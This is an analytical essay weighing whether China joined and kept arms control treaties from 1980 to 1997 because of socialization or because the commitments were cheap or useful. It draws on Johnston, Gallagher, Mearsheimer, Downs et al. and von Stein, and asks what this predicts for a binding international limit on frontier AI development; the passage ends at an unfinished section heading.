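# Has China been socialized into arms control, or does it comply when it pays? The treaty record and what it predicts for binding AI limits

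## What are the two readings, and what record do they try to explain?

Arms control is the attempt by states to limit weapons or their use by agreement. Most of the agreements that now apply worldwide to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons date from 1963 to 1997. For roughly the first half of that period, the People's Republic of China stayed outside the main nuclear agreements and denounced them as a fraud by the superpowers. It changed course from 1980, and by 1997 it had joined most of the multilateral treaties, meaning those open to many states. Scholars and officials disagree about why. Some hold that years of work inside arms control institutions changed what Chinese officials wanted. Others hold that China joined when doing so was useful or required little sacrifice, and otherwise stayed out.

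On 16 October 1964, the day of China's first atomic test, the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) called the test ban that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had signed in Moscow the year before "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Chinese government complained that Washington had since carried out several dozen underground tests, and that the three powers kept improving their weapons while asking others to give up the means of catching up. Vice Premier Chen Yi had used the same word in private in August 1963, when he proposed to Pakistan's ambassador that their two countries expose "the fraud of the three-country treaty", according to the Wilson Center's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier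 Chen Yi* (1963). Chen was asking for Pakistan's help, so the record is only modest evidence of what he privately believed.

In June 1966 the party newspaper, the *People's Daily*, ruled out joining the Moscow treaty or attending any disarmament conference, the New Zealand Press Association reported in *Limited Test Ban*. Two years later the newspaper attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which allows nuclear weapons only to states that had tested one before 1967. Its commentator wrote that the superpowers had imposed the treaty on everyone else "to bind them hand and foot", according to a translation in Peking Review (1968), Beijing's weekly for foreign readers. As late as May 1979 the state news agency, Xinhua, attacked SALT II, a US-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear forces, as the start of a new round in the arms race, NZPA-Reuter reported in *Chinese lash treaty*.

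In 1976 Moscow and Washington agreed to cap individual underground explosions for peaceful purposes at 150 kilotons. A writer in Peking Review (1976) objected that the cap still allowed every smaller explosion, and that in the two years since a similar agreement each side had set off more than ten underground explosions, with yields of up to 1,000 kilotons. On this argument, the superpowers had promised only what required no sacrifice. Western critics now make the same complaint about Chinese commitments.

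China never opposed disarmament as such. The 1964 statement also called for the complete prohibition of nuclear weapons and promised never to use them first. China's absence was not wholly its own choice, either. Taiwan held China's United Nations seat until 1971, and Gallagher (2019), in *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability*, notes that Beijing therefore lacked the diplomatic standing to object when test ban talks began in 1958.

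### What China joined, and on what terms

The change began in 1980, when China took a seat in the Geneva forum that became the Conference on Disarmament. The treaty dates below come from the Chinese Foreign Ministry's 2008 *List of Arms Control, Disarmament and Non-Proliferation Treaties that China has Joined*.

| Treaty or body | Subject | Signed | Ratified or acceded | Inspections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
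| Conference on Disarmament | Forum in which states negotiate arms control treaties by consensus | Member since 1980 | Does not apply | None |
| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) | Limits on mines, booby-traps, incendiary weapons and, later, blinding lasers | September 1981 | Ratified April 1982; further protocols November 1998 | None |
| Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) | Ban on developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons | No | Acceded November 1984 | None; states file yearly declarations |
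| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Ban on the spread of nuclear weapons beyond five states, China among them | No | Acceded March 1992 | Compulsory for states without nuclear weapons; China accepts them at sites it offers |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) | Ban on chemical weapons and destruction of existing stocks | January 1993 | Ratified April 1997 | Yes, routine |
| Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) | Ban on all nuclear explosions | September 1996 | Not ratified | Only once the treaty is in force, which it is not |

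China also took smaller steps. It joined the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty in 1983 and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civilian nuclear plants, in 1984. An agreement on IAEA inspections in China took effect in 1989. Gill and Medeiros, two American specialists on Chinese security policy, single out the NPT, the CWC and the test ban as treaties that Beijing signed despite having "previously lambasted" them for years. They also describe a growing number of officials working on arms control, including those in a department the Foreign Ministry created for it in 1997.

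The reversal is clearest for the NPT, which China joined in 1992 after its party newspaper had condemned it in 1968. It is less clear for the test ban, because the 1996 treaty also forbids underground explosions and so met China's main objection to the Moscow treaty. Neither of the treaties that China joined in the 1980s provides for inspections, while all three from the 1990s do. A government that was gradually learning to accept arms control would move in that order, but so would one that took the least demanding commitments first.

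### Signature, ratification, compliance and constraint

When a government signs a treaty, it declares that it intends to join. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties obliges a signatory to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it either ratifies or makes plain that it will not. By ratifying, the state consents to be bound by the full treaty. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the legislature, decides whether to ratify, and the government then deposits a formal document with the treaty's depositary. A state that missed the period for signature can accede, which has the same legal effect as ratification but takes only one step. China acceded to the BWC, twelve years after it opened for signature, and to the NPT.

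Ratification binds a state only once the treaty has entered into force. The test ban cannot enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it, and *History of the Treaty*, a page of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists nine that have not: China, the United States, Russia, India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, Egypt and North Korea. In *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2010), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs undertook to "continue to promote the ratification", but sixteen years later China has signed the treaty and still not ratified it.

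A state complies with a treaty when it does what the treaty requires. Verification is how the other parties check, whether through declarations, remote instruments, satellite images or inspectors on the ground. Treaties differ greatly in how much verification they include. The test ban has one of the fullest designs. Its protocol provides for an international monitoring system, on-site inspections and confidence-building measures, according to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*. Under the CWC, inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit declared sites.

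The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, so outsiders must weigh one government's word against another's. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says China has "strictly observed" the convention and cites the declarations China has filed every year since 1988. According to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, US State Department reports allege that China had an offensive biological weapons capability before it joined.

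Compliance alone does not show that a treaty constrained a state. A treaty constrains a state when it makes the state act differently than it otherwise would have, and the size of that difference is the depth of the commitment. In 1973, at the height of its hostility to superpower arms control, China signed a protocol to the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The protocol commits nuclear powers not to use or threaten to use their weapons against the region's states. China had already promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, so it had to change almost nothing to comply. Ending nuclear tests was a deeper commitment, because China's weapons designers lost a tool they had relied on for three decades. China had conducted 45 tests, by the Arms Control Association's count, the last on 29 July 1996, eight weeks before it signed the test ban.

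States also tend to join treaties they already intended to obey. Political scientists call this a selection effect, and it can make a treaty with a spotless compliance record seem to have changed behavior more than it did.

### The socialization reading and the instrumental reading

The socialization reading holds that taking part in international institutions changed Chinese policy by changing officials' preferences or their sensitivity to their country's standing. Its leading proponent is the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston, whose *Social States* (2007) follows Chinese diplomats between 1980 and 2000 through the Conference on Disarmament, the test ban, the CCW and the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue that South-East Asian governments hold with outside powers. He concluded that they accepted more cooperative and self-constraining commitments because they spent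 increasing time with other states' representatives. He attributes the change to mimicking (copying a group's procedures and language to cope in a new setting), social influence (changing conduct to win status or avoid shame) and persuasion (changing conduct because argument has changed what one believes or wants). He gives most weight to cases in which cooperation went against China's material power interests, since a theory of interests should not predict them. Gallagher, an arms control scholar at the University of Maryland, reports a smaller example, in which the heads of China's nuclear industry learned at IAEA meetings what other countries regarded as acceptable export controls.

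The instrumental reading holds that China keeps commitments only where they demand little of it, are useful or are enforced. Most who take this view are realists, who explain state behaviour by power and material interest. An early version appears in Nonproarchive's *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), a summary of a paper from the time of the US-Soviet arms talks. According to that paper, China sought respectability and a role as spokesman for the Third World while its ultimate goals, above all the freedom to expand its nuclear forces, stayed the same. Gallagher quotes more recent American sceptics to dispute them. Richard Weitz of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, denounced China's arms control policy as "free-riding at the world's expense". Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon strategist in the first Trump administration, found the Chinese "uninterested in meaningful steps" towards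 the kind of nuclear risk reduction that Washington and Moscow had worked out. Frank Klotz, a senior nuclear official under Obama, likewise saw no Chinese interest in formal talks on limiting its nuclear weapons. Colby and Klotz were speaking about nuclear forces, and their remarks do not explain why China joined other arms control agreements.

China's accession to the NPT offers evidence for both readings. China had material motives to join. Washington had made membership a condition for fully carrying out the nuclear cooperation agreement it signed with China in 1985, and China's nuclear industry pressed for accession. Gallagher also lists the growing number of developing countries that had joined, which made the treaty more legitimate in Chinese eyes and made membership matter for China's image as a responsible nuclear power. Johnston would call this concern for image social influence.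 A realist can answer that a good reputation is itself useful, and that Beijing judged it worth the constraints of membership.

Gallagher fits neither camp neatly. She thinks the commercial gains would not have been enough without the superpowers' own nuclear cuts between 1987 and 1991, and she denies that Chinese officials "learned" to think about arms control as Americans do. In her account, progress came when Chinese leaders believed that the other nuclear powers were moving towards China's ideas. If she is right, some of what looks like a change in China was a change in its surroundings, which is a bigger problem for Johnston than for the realists.

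Both camps accept that China joined the treaties, and no one seriously argues that the accessions were entirely a sham. China's conduct since then has varied by treaty. Meier and Staack (2022), in *Engaging China on Multilateral Arms Control*, write that the OPCW inspects sites in China without major problems, but that Beijing has helped Russia shield Syria from the consequences of using chemical weapons. China has not joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, though it attends their meetings as an observer. It joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear export controls, in 2004 and has since sold Pakistan reactors in breach of the group's guidelines, according to the Arms Control Association.

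Proponents of both readings also agree that no treaty caps China's nuclear arsenal. The NPT recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state without limiting its warheads, and the test ban would restrict the development of new designs but not the number of warheads. The Arms Control Association puts the arsenal at 240 warheads in 2011, 280 in 2018 and 410 in March 2023. Beijing has refused to join US-Russian talks on limits, and Meier and Staack expect it to keep refusing while its forces remain far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

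The dispute now matters beyond weapons treaties because a frontier AI limit, meaning a binding international cap or ban on developing the most capable AI systems, would achieve little if China stayed out or cheated. If the socialization reading is right, years inside such an agreement might lead Chinese officials to keep it even when China would gain by breaking it. If the instrumental reading is right, they would keep it only as long as its benefits and verification outweighed the gains from breaking it.

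## How could taking part in institutions change what China wants?

If the socialization reading is right, what diplomats experience in meetings ends up changing what their government does. Johnston has spent much of his career studying how this could happen. In his January 1996 article *Learning Versus Adaptation*, he asked which of the two better described the change in China's arms control policy. Officials learn, in this sense, when they revise their basic beliefs about what makes their country secure, and adapt when they change their tactics but not their beliefs or goals.

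Adaptation would fit the view that China complies when it benefits, but adaptation and learning are not the only possibilities. A delegate may copy his colleagues' methods because he does not know what else to do, or give way because he dislikes being the only one to say no. Either way, he has learned nothing about security, and nobody has rewarded or threatened him. Johnston built his later theory to cover such behaviour. *Treating International Institutions as Social Environments* (Johnston 2001) explains how social influence and persuasion work, and *Social States* adds mimicking.

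In a chapter for Ikenberry and Mastanduno's *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific* (2003), Johnston writes that most scholars of international relations recognise two ways an institution can make a state more cooperative. It can use rewards and punishments, or it can strengthen domestic groups that already favoured cooperation. Neither changes what anyone wants. Johnston adds a third way, socialization, in which newcomers to a group adopt its ways of thinking and behaving through contact with its members.

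Contractual institutionalists, Johnston's term for theorists who study institutions as bargains between self-interested states, assume that delegates leave a negotiation with the same preferences they brought. This makes bargaining easier to model and spares them from guessing at preferences that nobody can observe directly. Constructivists, who hold that shared ideas shape what states want, put socialization at the centre of their work. But Johnston complains that they mostly show that a global norm and a matching local practice exist at the same time, without showing how one led to the other. He therefore studies individuals and small groups, since the people who attend meetings are diplomats, analysts and officers.

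China suited Johnston's purpose because its leaders had long practised realpolitik, the doctrine that states compete for security and must rely on their own strength. It had also moved into international institutions faster, and from a lower starting point, than any other major power. One senior Chinese analyst told him that before joining the ASEAN Regional Forum, China did not know its interests on many regional security questions, because nobody had needed to do the research. If so, some Chinese preferences took shape only after China had joined.

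Of the three mechanisms, only persuasion changes what an official believes. Decades earlier, the psychologist Herbert Kelman had similarly distinguished internalization from compliance and from identification with a group. A government could therefore be thoroughly socialized in Johnston's sense without internalizing any norm of arms control. Its good conduct would then depend on its diplomats' routines and on the audience they faced.

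### Mimicking at the Conference on Disarmament

Chinese diplomats were newcomers to the Conference on Disarmament and prudently copied the delegates around them. According to David Ambrosetti, a French political scientist who reviewed Johnston's book in 2010, they learned to prepare working papers, the documents in which delegations set out proposals, and came to argue in technical terms instead of making political speeches.

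The copying created work in Beijing. The Foreign Ministry needed people to draft papers and follow negotiations that were becoming faster and more complex, so it built up a group of arms control specialists. They competed with the army and with the scientists and industrialists who ran the nuclear weapons programme. Technical knowledge gave the diplomats an advantage, and they eventually took the lead in coordinating policy between ministries. By then many officials had a professional stake in the talks, which gave China a bureaucratic reason to keep attending.

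The specialists later competed with each other. As the ASEAN Regional Forum moved towards measures that resembled formal arms control, the ministry's Asia Department had to defend its role against the new arms control department. This suggests that officials in both departments expected the work to continue.

None of this required a change of belief. A diplomat can write an excellent working paper and still think that the Americans want a treaty to keep their lead. Realists can add that any state facing complicated negotiations would hire experts, who are as useful for avoiding commitments as for making them. The growth of the bureaucracy is therefore weak evidence about what China wanted, but better evidence that it would keep negotiating, since officials who have built careers on a negotiation will tend to argue against walking out.

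Johnston's account of institutional design covers social influence and persuasion. Mimicking seems to require much less of an institution, perhaps only settled procedures and a newcomer who does not know them. The forum's size and voting rule should matter little, and the effect should fade as the newcomer gains experience.

### Social influence and the landmine protocol

An official who responds to social influence knows the rules and values his standing for its own sake. Johnston separates this from persuasion because constructivists had tended to lump the two together as international "pressure". A delegate who gives way to avoid embarrassment changes his vote without changing his opinion. Praise and blame influence an official only when they come from a group with which he at least partly identifies.

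Diplomats carry the pressure home by reporting that China is isolated, warning about its image as a responsible power, and looking for a compromise that their superiors will accept. Johnston's strongest case is the test ban. A smaller one, also from 1996, is the amended landmine protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which set new standards for anti-personnel mines to reduce harm to civilians. The Chinese army stood to lose from the protocol because it earned good money from selling mines. In Johnston's account, Chinese negotiators looked for a middle position that would spare China condemnation for blocking the agreement.

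He also discusses cases where pressure failed. China refused to sign the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, and was unmoved by criticism of its human rights record. Ambrosetti finds these counter-examples among the most instructive parts of the book. The Ottawa campaign bypassed the usual negotiations between governments, and non-governmental organisations made its moral demands in public, before an audience whose approval Chinese diplomats were not seeking.

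The contrast between the two landmine agreements fits the theory, but it fits equally well with China choosing the agreement that required it to give up less. The amended protocol, which China accepted, let it keep its mines and changed how manufacturers had to build them. The Ottawa Convention, which China rejected, would have required it to give up the mines. A clearer test would need a treaty that required a large sacrifice, with strong pressure from an audience China valued, or one that required little, with no such pressure.

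Social influence should be strongest where persuasion is weak. A large membership helps, because each additional state adds to the praise or blame. It also helps if everyone can see how each state behaves and if delegates have little autonomy, since the leadership at home has to feel the embarrassment too. The effect of the decision rule is less obvious. A recorded vote shows who objected, but Johnston cites research on European security talks which suggests that consensus puts more pressure on a holdout. A state that loses a vote can claim to have stood on principle, whereas blocking consensus threatens the working of the whole institution.

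Ambrosetti doubts that Johnston can separate status from power as clearly as his argument requires. Officials with a good international reputation may find it easier to obtain money and authority at home, so a concern for image can have material motives. Powerful states may also have pressured others one at a time to create what looked like group disapproval. If so, some of what Johnston counts as social influence was ordinary pressure that reached Beijing indirectly.

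### Persuasion and the ASEAN Regional Forum

Johnston draws on social psychology to explain how persuasion happens. An official may think hard about new information and decide the argument is sound. This is more likely in repeated meetings with plenty of new material, and less likely when the challenged belief is part of a larger set of ideas about enemies. An official may instead trust the messenger, especially one he likes or sees as an authority, and liking tends to grow with contact. He is easier to convince if he has few fixed opinions on the subject, and harder to convince if he has publicly committed himself to a position, because he does not want to look inconsistent.

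He infers from this which features of an institution should make persuasion more likely. The ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994, had most of them.

| Feature | What favours persuasion | Reason | The Regional Forum in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Small | People listen more readily to members of their own group | 22 states, often with the same people attending |
| Standing of members | A few members whom others accept as authorities | Newcomers rely on expert sources | Not among the advantages Johnston lists |
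| Decision rule | Consensus | Members have to deliberate | Consensus |
| Mandate | Discussion | With no gains to divide, delegates need not defend a fixed position | Discussion |
| Autonomy of delegates | High | Governments leave room for new ideas when they are not paying close attention | Fairly high at first, as the forum was marginal to Beijing and the army was not fully involved |

The forum also promoted ideas at odds with realpolitik. Its members endorsed common security, the view that states become safer by reassuring one another than by seeking military superiority. Before China joined, Chinese officials and analysts were highly sceptical of these ideas, both in public and in internal writings. They expected the United States or Japan to dominate any regional body, and they feared that China would lose the advantage of dealing with smaller neighbours one at a time. At the first meeting,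 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen kept to traditional formulas about sovereign states and peaceful coexistence.

Johnston sees the language begin to change in late 1996, after the period his *Learning Versus Adaptation* covers. That November Shi Chunlai, a former ambassador to India, and a co-author used the term "common security" in a paper for a workshop in Paris. Early in 1997 Chinese participants at a seminar in Canada proposed their own version, "mutual security", which one of them explained as meaning that "for you to be secure, your neighbor had to be secure". By December the foreign minister was using the phrase. In 1998 the Foreign Ministry commissioned a study from a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who advised that China's own behaviour was one reason others feared its rise. The specialist argued that China should therefore signal that it broadly accepted the existing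 international rules while trying to moderate them from within.

Supporters of the new idea pointed to a treaty of April 1996 in which China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan limited military exercises near their borders and agreed to admit observers. The treaty grew out of border talks in the early 1990s, when Soviet negotiators proposed measures that Moscow had already agreed with Western Europe. The Chinese negotiators were at first unsure what the terms meant, and their ministry needed explanations as well as translations. This episode is the closest Johnston's evidence comes to showing officials learning a new concept. It also complicates his argument about the Regional Forum, because the treaty that China's reformers cited as a model came from a negotiation in which China had an obvious interest in a quiet frontier.

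China's conduct in the forum changed as well. In 1994 it objected to working groups that would meet between the annual sessions. A year later it accepted them after quibbling over the name and the time limit, and in 1996 it offered to co-chair one, which it did with the Philippines in March 1997. It had opposed preventive diplomacy, meaning efforts by the forum to head off conflicts between members, but by February 2000 it had submitted its own paper on the subject, which required the consent of every party to a dispute. In 1995 it let the forum discuss the South China Sea, a few months after it had built a post on the disputed Mischief Reef. But it also had "conflict resolution mechanisms" struck from the forum's plans, because the phrase implied a right to intervene. Some of its proposals were plainly self-serving, such as one to end members' surveillance of each other.

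The most telling evidence concerns a few officials. A division of the Asia Department handled Forum policy with perhaps eight or ten overworked officers, and a couple of them did most of the preparation. Foreign diplomats told Johnston that these officers wanted to tie China into regional institutions gradually, so that its leaders would one day find themselves bound. According to a senior Canadian official, Chinese delegates apparently did not report home when others held up Europe's security conference as a model, because that body also dealt with human rights. Other Canadian diplomats said the Chinese sometimes helped them word proposals so that Beijing would accept them. At a 1997 meeting in Beijing, with many army observers present, the same officers stuck to a proposal they had earlier hinted they might drop.

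Officials who merely carried out instructions would have had no reason to filter their own reports. These anecdotes come from foreigners, who may have overestimated their influence, but they describe officials who took a risk by withholding information from Beijing.

### From a few officials to a government

Even if Johnston is right about these officers, he has to explain how they could influence a government. He says new language changes what people can argue for at home. Before China could join the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in the early 1980s, its leaders had to revise the Leninist doctrine that war was inevitable, because opponents could use that doctrine to argue against any dealings with capitalist institutions. The revision removed an objection to joining, though it did not cause China to join. Johnston thinks "mutual security" had a similar effect in the 1990s,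 by giving supporters of multilateral talks an official phrase they could cite.

The language of reassurance can also constrain people who do not believe it. A government that praises reassurance in public can be accused of hypocrisy when it threatens a neighbour, and hardliners find it harder to propose policies that openly contradict the official line. This constraint works through social influence rather than persuasion, and it can give a few converts a disproportionate effect. It depends, though, on leaders who mind being called hypocrites.

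Johnston does not claim to have traced this process to China's top leaders. He concedes that he treats part of policymaking as a black box and would need to know far more about how China's secretive system works. He argues that officials may be socialized and still lose the policy debate in Beijing. That is a fair defence of the theory of persuasion, but socialization can explain Chinese policy only if those officials sometimes win.

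### Objections and replies

Johnston considers four rival explanations for China's conduct in the forum. One is that rewards or threats induced China to cooperate. He answers that the forum could use neither, and that the United States, the government best placed to do so, was itself ambivalent about the forum. But China had broader reasons to court its neighbours. After the Tiananmen killings of 1989, it wanted to end its diplomatic isolation, and it valued South-East Asian support against Western criticism of its human rights record. These motives could have led China to cooperate without any explicit reward for joining the forum.

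Another possibility is that China talked about cooperation to lull the others. Johnston argues that a deceiver would have resisted more as the forum's agenda became more intrusive, whereas China grew more comfortable. Beijing may also have wanted to discredit American alliances in Asia. Johnston replies that the keenest advocates of mutual security were Foreign Ministry specialists and analysts relatively friendly to the United States. The sharpest critics of the alliances were in the army, which made proposals aimed at American forces in 1995 and 1996, before the new language existed. He grants that hardliners later used the language for their own purposes. Ambrosetti thinks Johnston struggles to rule out that Chinese leaders wanted a counterweight to American pressure.

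The objection Johnston takes most seriously is that China kept its old preferences and simply learned that the forum was harmless. He answers that people interpret information through the beliefs they already hold, so a realpolitik government should have found the forum's growing ambitions alarming. The officers who attended were reassured, and they worried that colleagues at home would not be. But the officers had seen in the meetings how little the forum could do, and their colleagues had not, so better information would produce the same difference even if the officers' preferences had not changed.

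Reviewers also question the evidence. Johnston conducted more than 120 interviews with Chinese officials and with North American, Japanese and Singaporean practitioners. Olson (2012), in *Challenging the Predominant Modes of Thought*, notes that the interviews were all anonymous and date from 1996 to 2001, and that it is hard to show that a change in individual diplomats caused a change in national behaviour. He adds that Johnston looks only at how the Chinese changed and ignores how contact with them changed others. Ambrosetti thinks the argument is weakest where it relies on official speeches, because a speech cannot show whether the speaker has been persuaded. Johnston partly answers this by comparing the speeches with private conversations and conduct. He calls the evidence for internalization indirect and describes the forum study as a test of plausibility, since Asia had too few security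 institutions for a systematic comparison.

The army is the largest gap in this account. Johnston found its officers among the strongest sceptics of the new thinking, and they controlled much of what other states wanted China to disclose. The record on military openness bears this out, since China was open while that required little sacrifice and became less so as soon as openness conflicted with its position on Taiwan. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies*, credit China's first arms control white paper, in November 1995, partly to pressure from the forum, whose members had urged one another that August to publish defence policy statements. They also judge that the white paper disclosed little new. China reported its arms trade to a United Nations register every year until 1998, when it stopped in protest because the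 United States had listed its exports to Taiwan. When relations with the United States soured in 1999, exchanges with the American military were among the first things to stop.

*Social States* ends in 2000, and Johnston's theory gives reasons for caution in applying the book's findings to later years. Newcomers are the easiest to socialize, and by 2000 Chinese diplomats had two decades of experience in arms control. The officers at the Regional Forum were free to change their minds partly because Beijing was not paying much attention. For a negotiation its leaders considered vital, Beijing would send experienced delegates with tight instructions, who would be hard to persuade.

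## Why might the same record show only cheap or useful commitments?

Johnston started with a few diplomats and worked up to the state, whereas the instrumental reading starts with the state and needs no theory about what its diplomats believe. On this view, powerful states write international rules to suit themselves, and governments mostly sign treaties they already expect to keep. When a treaty requires a real sacrifice, a government keeps it only if it would lose more by breaking it. Several scholars developed these arguments separately, most of them without China in mind.

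### Institutions as reflections of power

Mearsheimer's *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994) makes the realist case in stark terms, responding to Western leaders who hoped that bodies such as NATO and the European Community would keep the peace after the Cold War. He defines an institution as a set of rules for how states should cooperate and compete, and points out that states must choose to obey them because nobody can force them to. In his view, institutions are "basically a reflection of the distribution of power in the world" and matter only at the margins.

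He starts from five assumptions about international politics. No authority stands above states. Every state has some means of attacking others. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which can change from harmless to hostile. Every state wants above all to survive. Each plans rationally to that end, though it may miscalculate. Such states often cooperate, but the competition for security limits how far they cooperate.

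The timing of China's accessions fits the realist account, in which Beijing accepted rules it was too weak to rewrite. Medeiros (2002), in *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes*, reports that Chinese leaders predicted a decline in American influence in the early 1990s and were surprised by how strong the United States became after the Gulf War. China joined the three most demanding treaties on its list between 1992 and 1997.

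Ruggie, replying to Mearsheimer, objects that power does not explain why the rules took the form they did. After 1945 American policymakers wanted to manage the balance of power, but they also had institutional aims, which showed in their support for the United Nations, NATO and European unification. Realists consistently opposed these aims. If Ruggie is right, the strongest state built institutions that realists thought it had no reason to build.

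Two American specialists applied the realist view to China in the 1990s. Thomas Christensen argued that Beijing joined international organisations to avoid losing face and influence, but did not let them stop it from pursuing its own security and economic interests. Samuel Kim, who studied China's conduct at the United Nations, concluded that it sought the most rights for the fewest duties. Kim's description fits China well in the 1980s, when it joined many international bodies but accepted no inspections of its weapons. It fits less well with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows foreign inspectors into Chinese plants.

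### High compliance and shallow treaties

In the early 1990s, legal scholars and political scientists including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and Oran Young found that states generally keep their agreements although hardly anyone enforces them. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of administrative capacity or events beyond a government's control, and they recommended consultation and technical help over punishment.

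Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that states mostly comply with treaties but disputed what this shows about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who has cut the music budget. She counts the mistakes at fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district that kept its funding, finds about the same number, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But her orchestras now play easier pieces. Governments likewise choose which commitments to make, and they rarely spend years negotiating a treaty that they expect the parties to break, so a good compliance record may reflect easy commitments.

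To show why deeper treaties need more enforcement, the paper models two states that each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating while the other complies. As the promised cut grows, the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. The only deterrent is the threat that the injured state will suspend the agreement. Threatening to suspend it for two periods is enough to sustain a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to abandon it permanently can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The penalty must at least cancel the cheating state's gain, but it need not match the harm to the other state.

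Much of their evidence comes from arms control. The first SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers but let both sides add submarine missiles. SALT II would have let the total number of weapons rise by 50 to 70 percent. Xinhua complained in 1979 that SALT II opened a new round in the arms race, and the American scholars reached a similar conclusion seventeen years later. The most ambitious treaty in their survey, the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, was the one that governments broke most often. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95 percent heavier than Tokyo had announced, and two American aircraft carriers also exceeded the limit.

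The START treaty is harder for them to explain, because it cut American and Soviet warheads deeply, by about 40 percent as counted under its rules, and had no provision for punishment. They answer that nobody can measure how much of the cut was due to the treaty, because the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and nobody knows how many warheads it would otherwise have kept.

Gill and Medeiros similarly judge that China's early commitments, namely the treaties on outer space, the seabed and Antarctica and the protocols on nuclear-weapon-free zones, put no real limit on its arsenal or on where it deployed its weapons. China also avoided deeper commitments. In the early 1980s it said it would consider joining talks on strategic weapons once Washington and Moscow had halved their arsenals. By 1988, with such cuts in prospect, it was asking for "drastic" or "substantial" reductions instead. The change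 in wording suggests that China wanted to stay out, since a government that wanted to join might have welcomed the progress.

The test ban is harder to dismiss as shallow. Downs and colleagues suggest estimating a treaty's depth by comparing its terms with the state of affairs at signature, or with the trend before it. China had tested more than once a year on average since 1964 and did not stop until weeks before it signed, so by either measure the ban required a real change. Their explanation for START, a change of government, does not apply, because China had the same government before and after it signed. A sceptic has to make the factual argument that China had already finished the tests it needed.

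### Treaties that screen

*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein 2005) examines how far treaties merely screen for states that would have behaved well anyway. It uses data on up to 133 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) between 1967 and 1997. Members that accept Article VIII of the IMF's founding treaty promise not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions. Governments restricted payments about 26 percent of the time after accepting the article, compared with about 76 percent when they had not accepted it.

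Von Stein found that most of the change came before governments signed, so the gap does not prove that the promise worked. The share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 percent in the years just before they signed. After she allowed for other measurable differences, governments that would sign within four years behaved no differently from those that had already signed. She compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug, so doctors cannot separate its effect from the condition that led patients to want it. Using a statistical method meant to capture unmeasured reasons for signing, such as a government's commitment to open markets, she concluded that the legal promise itself did little to constrain governments.

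Simmons and Hopkins (2005) disputed this in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, a reply to von Stein's re-examination of Simmons's earlier study. They agree that selection is a real problem, but argue that a treaty can screen and constrain at once, so evidence of screening does not rule out constraint. They also question von Stein's statistical method, which relies on strong assumptions about how the unmeasured factors are distributed.

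Neither side wrote about weapons. IMF officials urge members to lift restrictions first and discourage them from accepting the article until they have. But no comparable body checks whether a state has already changed its behaviour before it joins the Biological Weapons Convention or the NPT. A government can therefore join an arms treaty early, and what it does afterwards is more revealing.

China joined the NPT in 1992, but Chinese exporters later sold ring magnets, which can be used to enrich uranium, to a Pakistani nuclear plant that was not under international inspection. In May 1996, after Washington threatened sanctions, Beijing pledged not to assist such plants again. China would not have needed this second pledge if joining the treaty had merely confirmed an existing policy of compliance. But the pledge does not favour the socialization reading either, because it followed a threat.

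### Arms control that works only when nobody needs it

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, argued that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", because hostile states cannot agree on the limits they need, while friendly states can agree but have little to fear from each other's weapons. At a symposium in September 2025, Michaela Dodge endorsed Gray's view and cited the many agreements of the 1990s as evidence that arms cuts follow reconciliation. Her remarks appear in *Challenging the Arms Control Mythology* (2026), a collection of talks published by the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank hostile to most arms control.

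China signed the test ban in September 1996, six months after its missile tests near Taiwan led Washington to send two aircraft carrier groups to the area. Gray could reply that the treaty must therefore have been unimportant, but no treaty could prove him wrong if every agreement between rivals counts as unimportant because they managed to reach it.

Another speaker, Susan Koch, a former American arms control official, offered more useful evidence. She studied four governments that broke disarmament commitments: Germany after the First World War, the Soviet Union with a radar that violated the treaty on missile defences, Iraq after 1991, and North Korea. Only the Soviet case ended well. In three of the four, the violator cared far more about breaking the rule than the enforcers cared about upholding it. Koch also concluded that authoritarian governments are more prone to cheat than democracies,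 but Germany was a parliamentary democracy in the 1920s, and the American aircraft carriers of that decade also count against her conclusion.

Dodge quoted an argument Fred Iklé had made decades earlier, before he became a senior Pentagon official under Reagan. Iklé argued that detecting a violation is not enough, because whether the cheat gains depends on how the other parties respond.

### A rule for when a state complies

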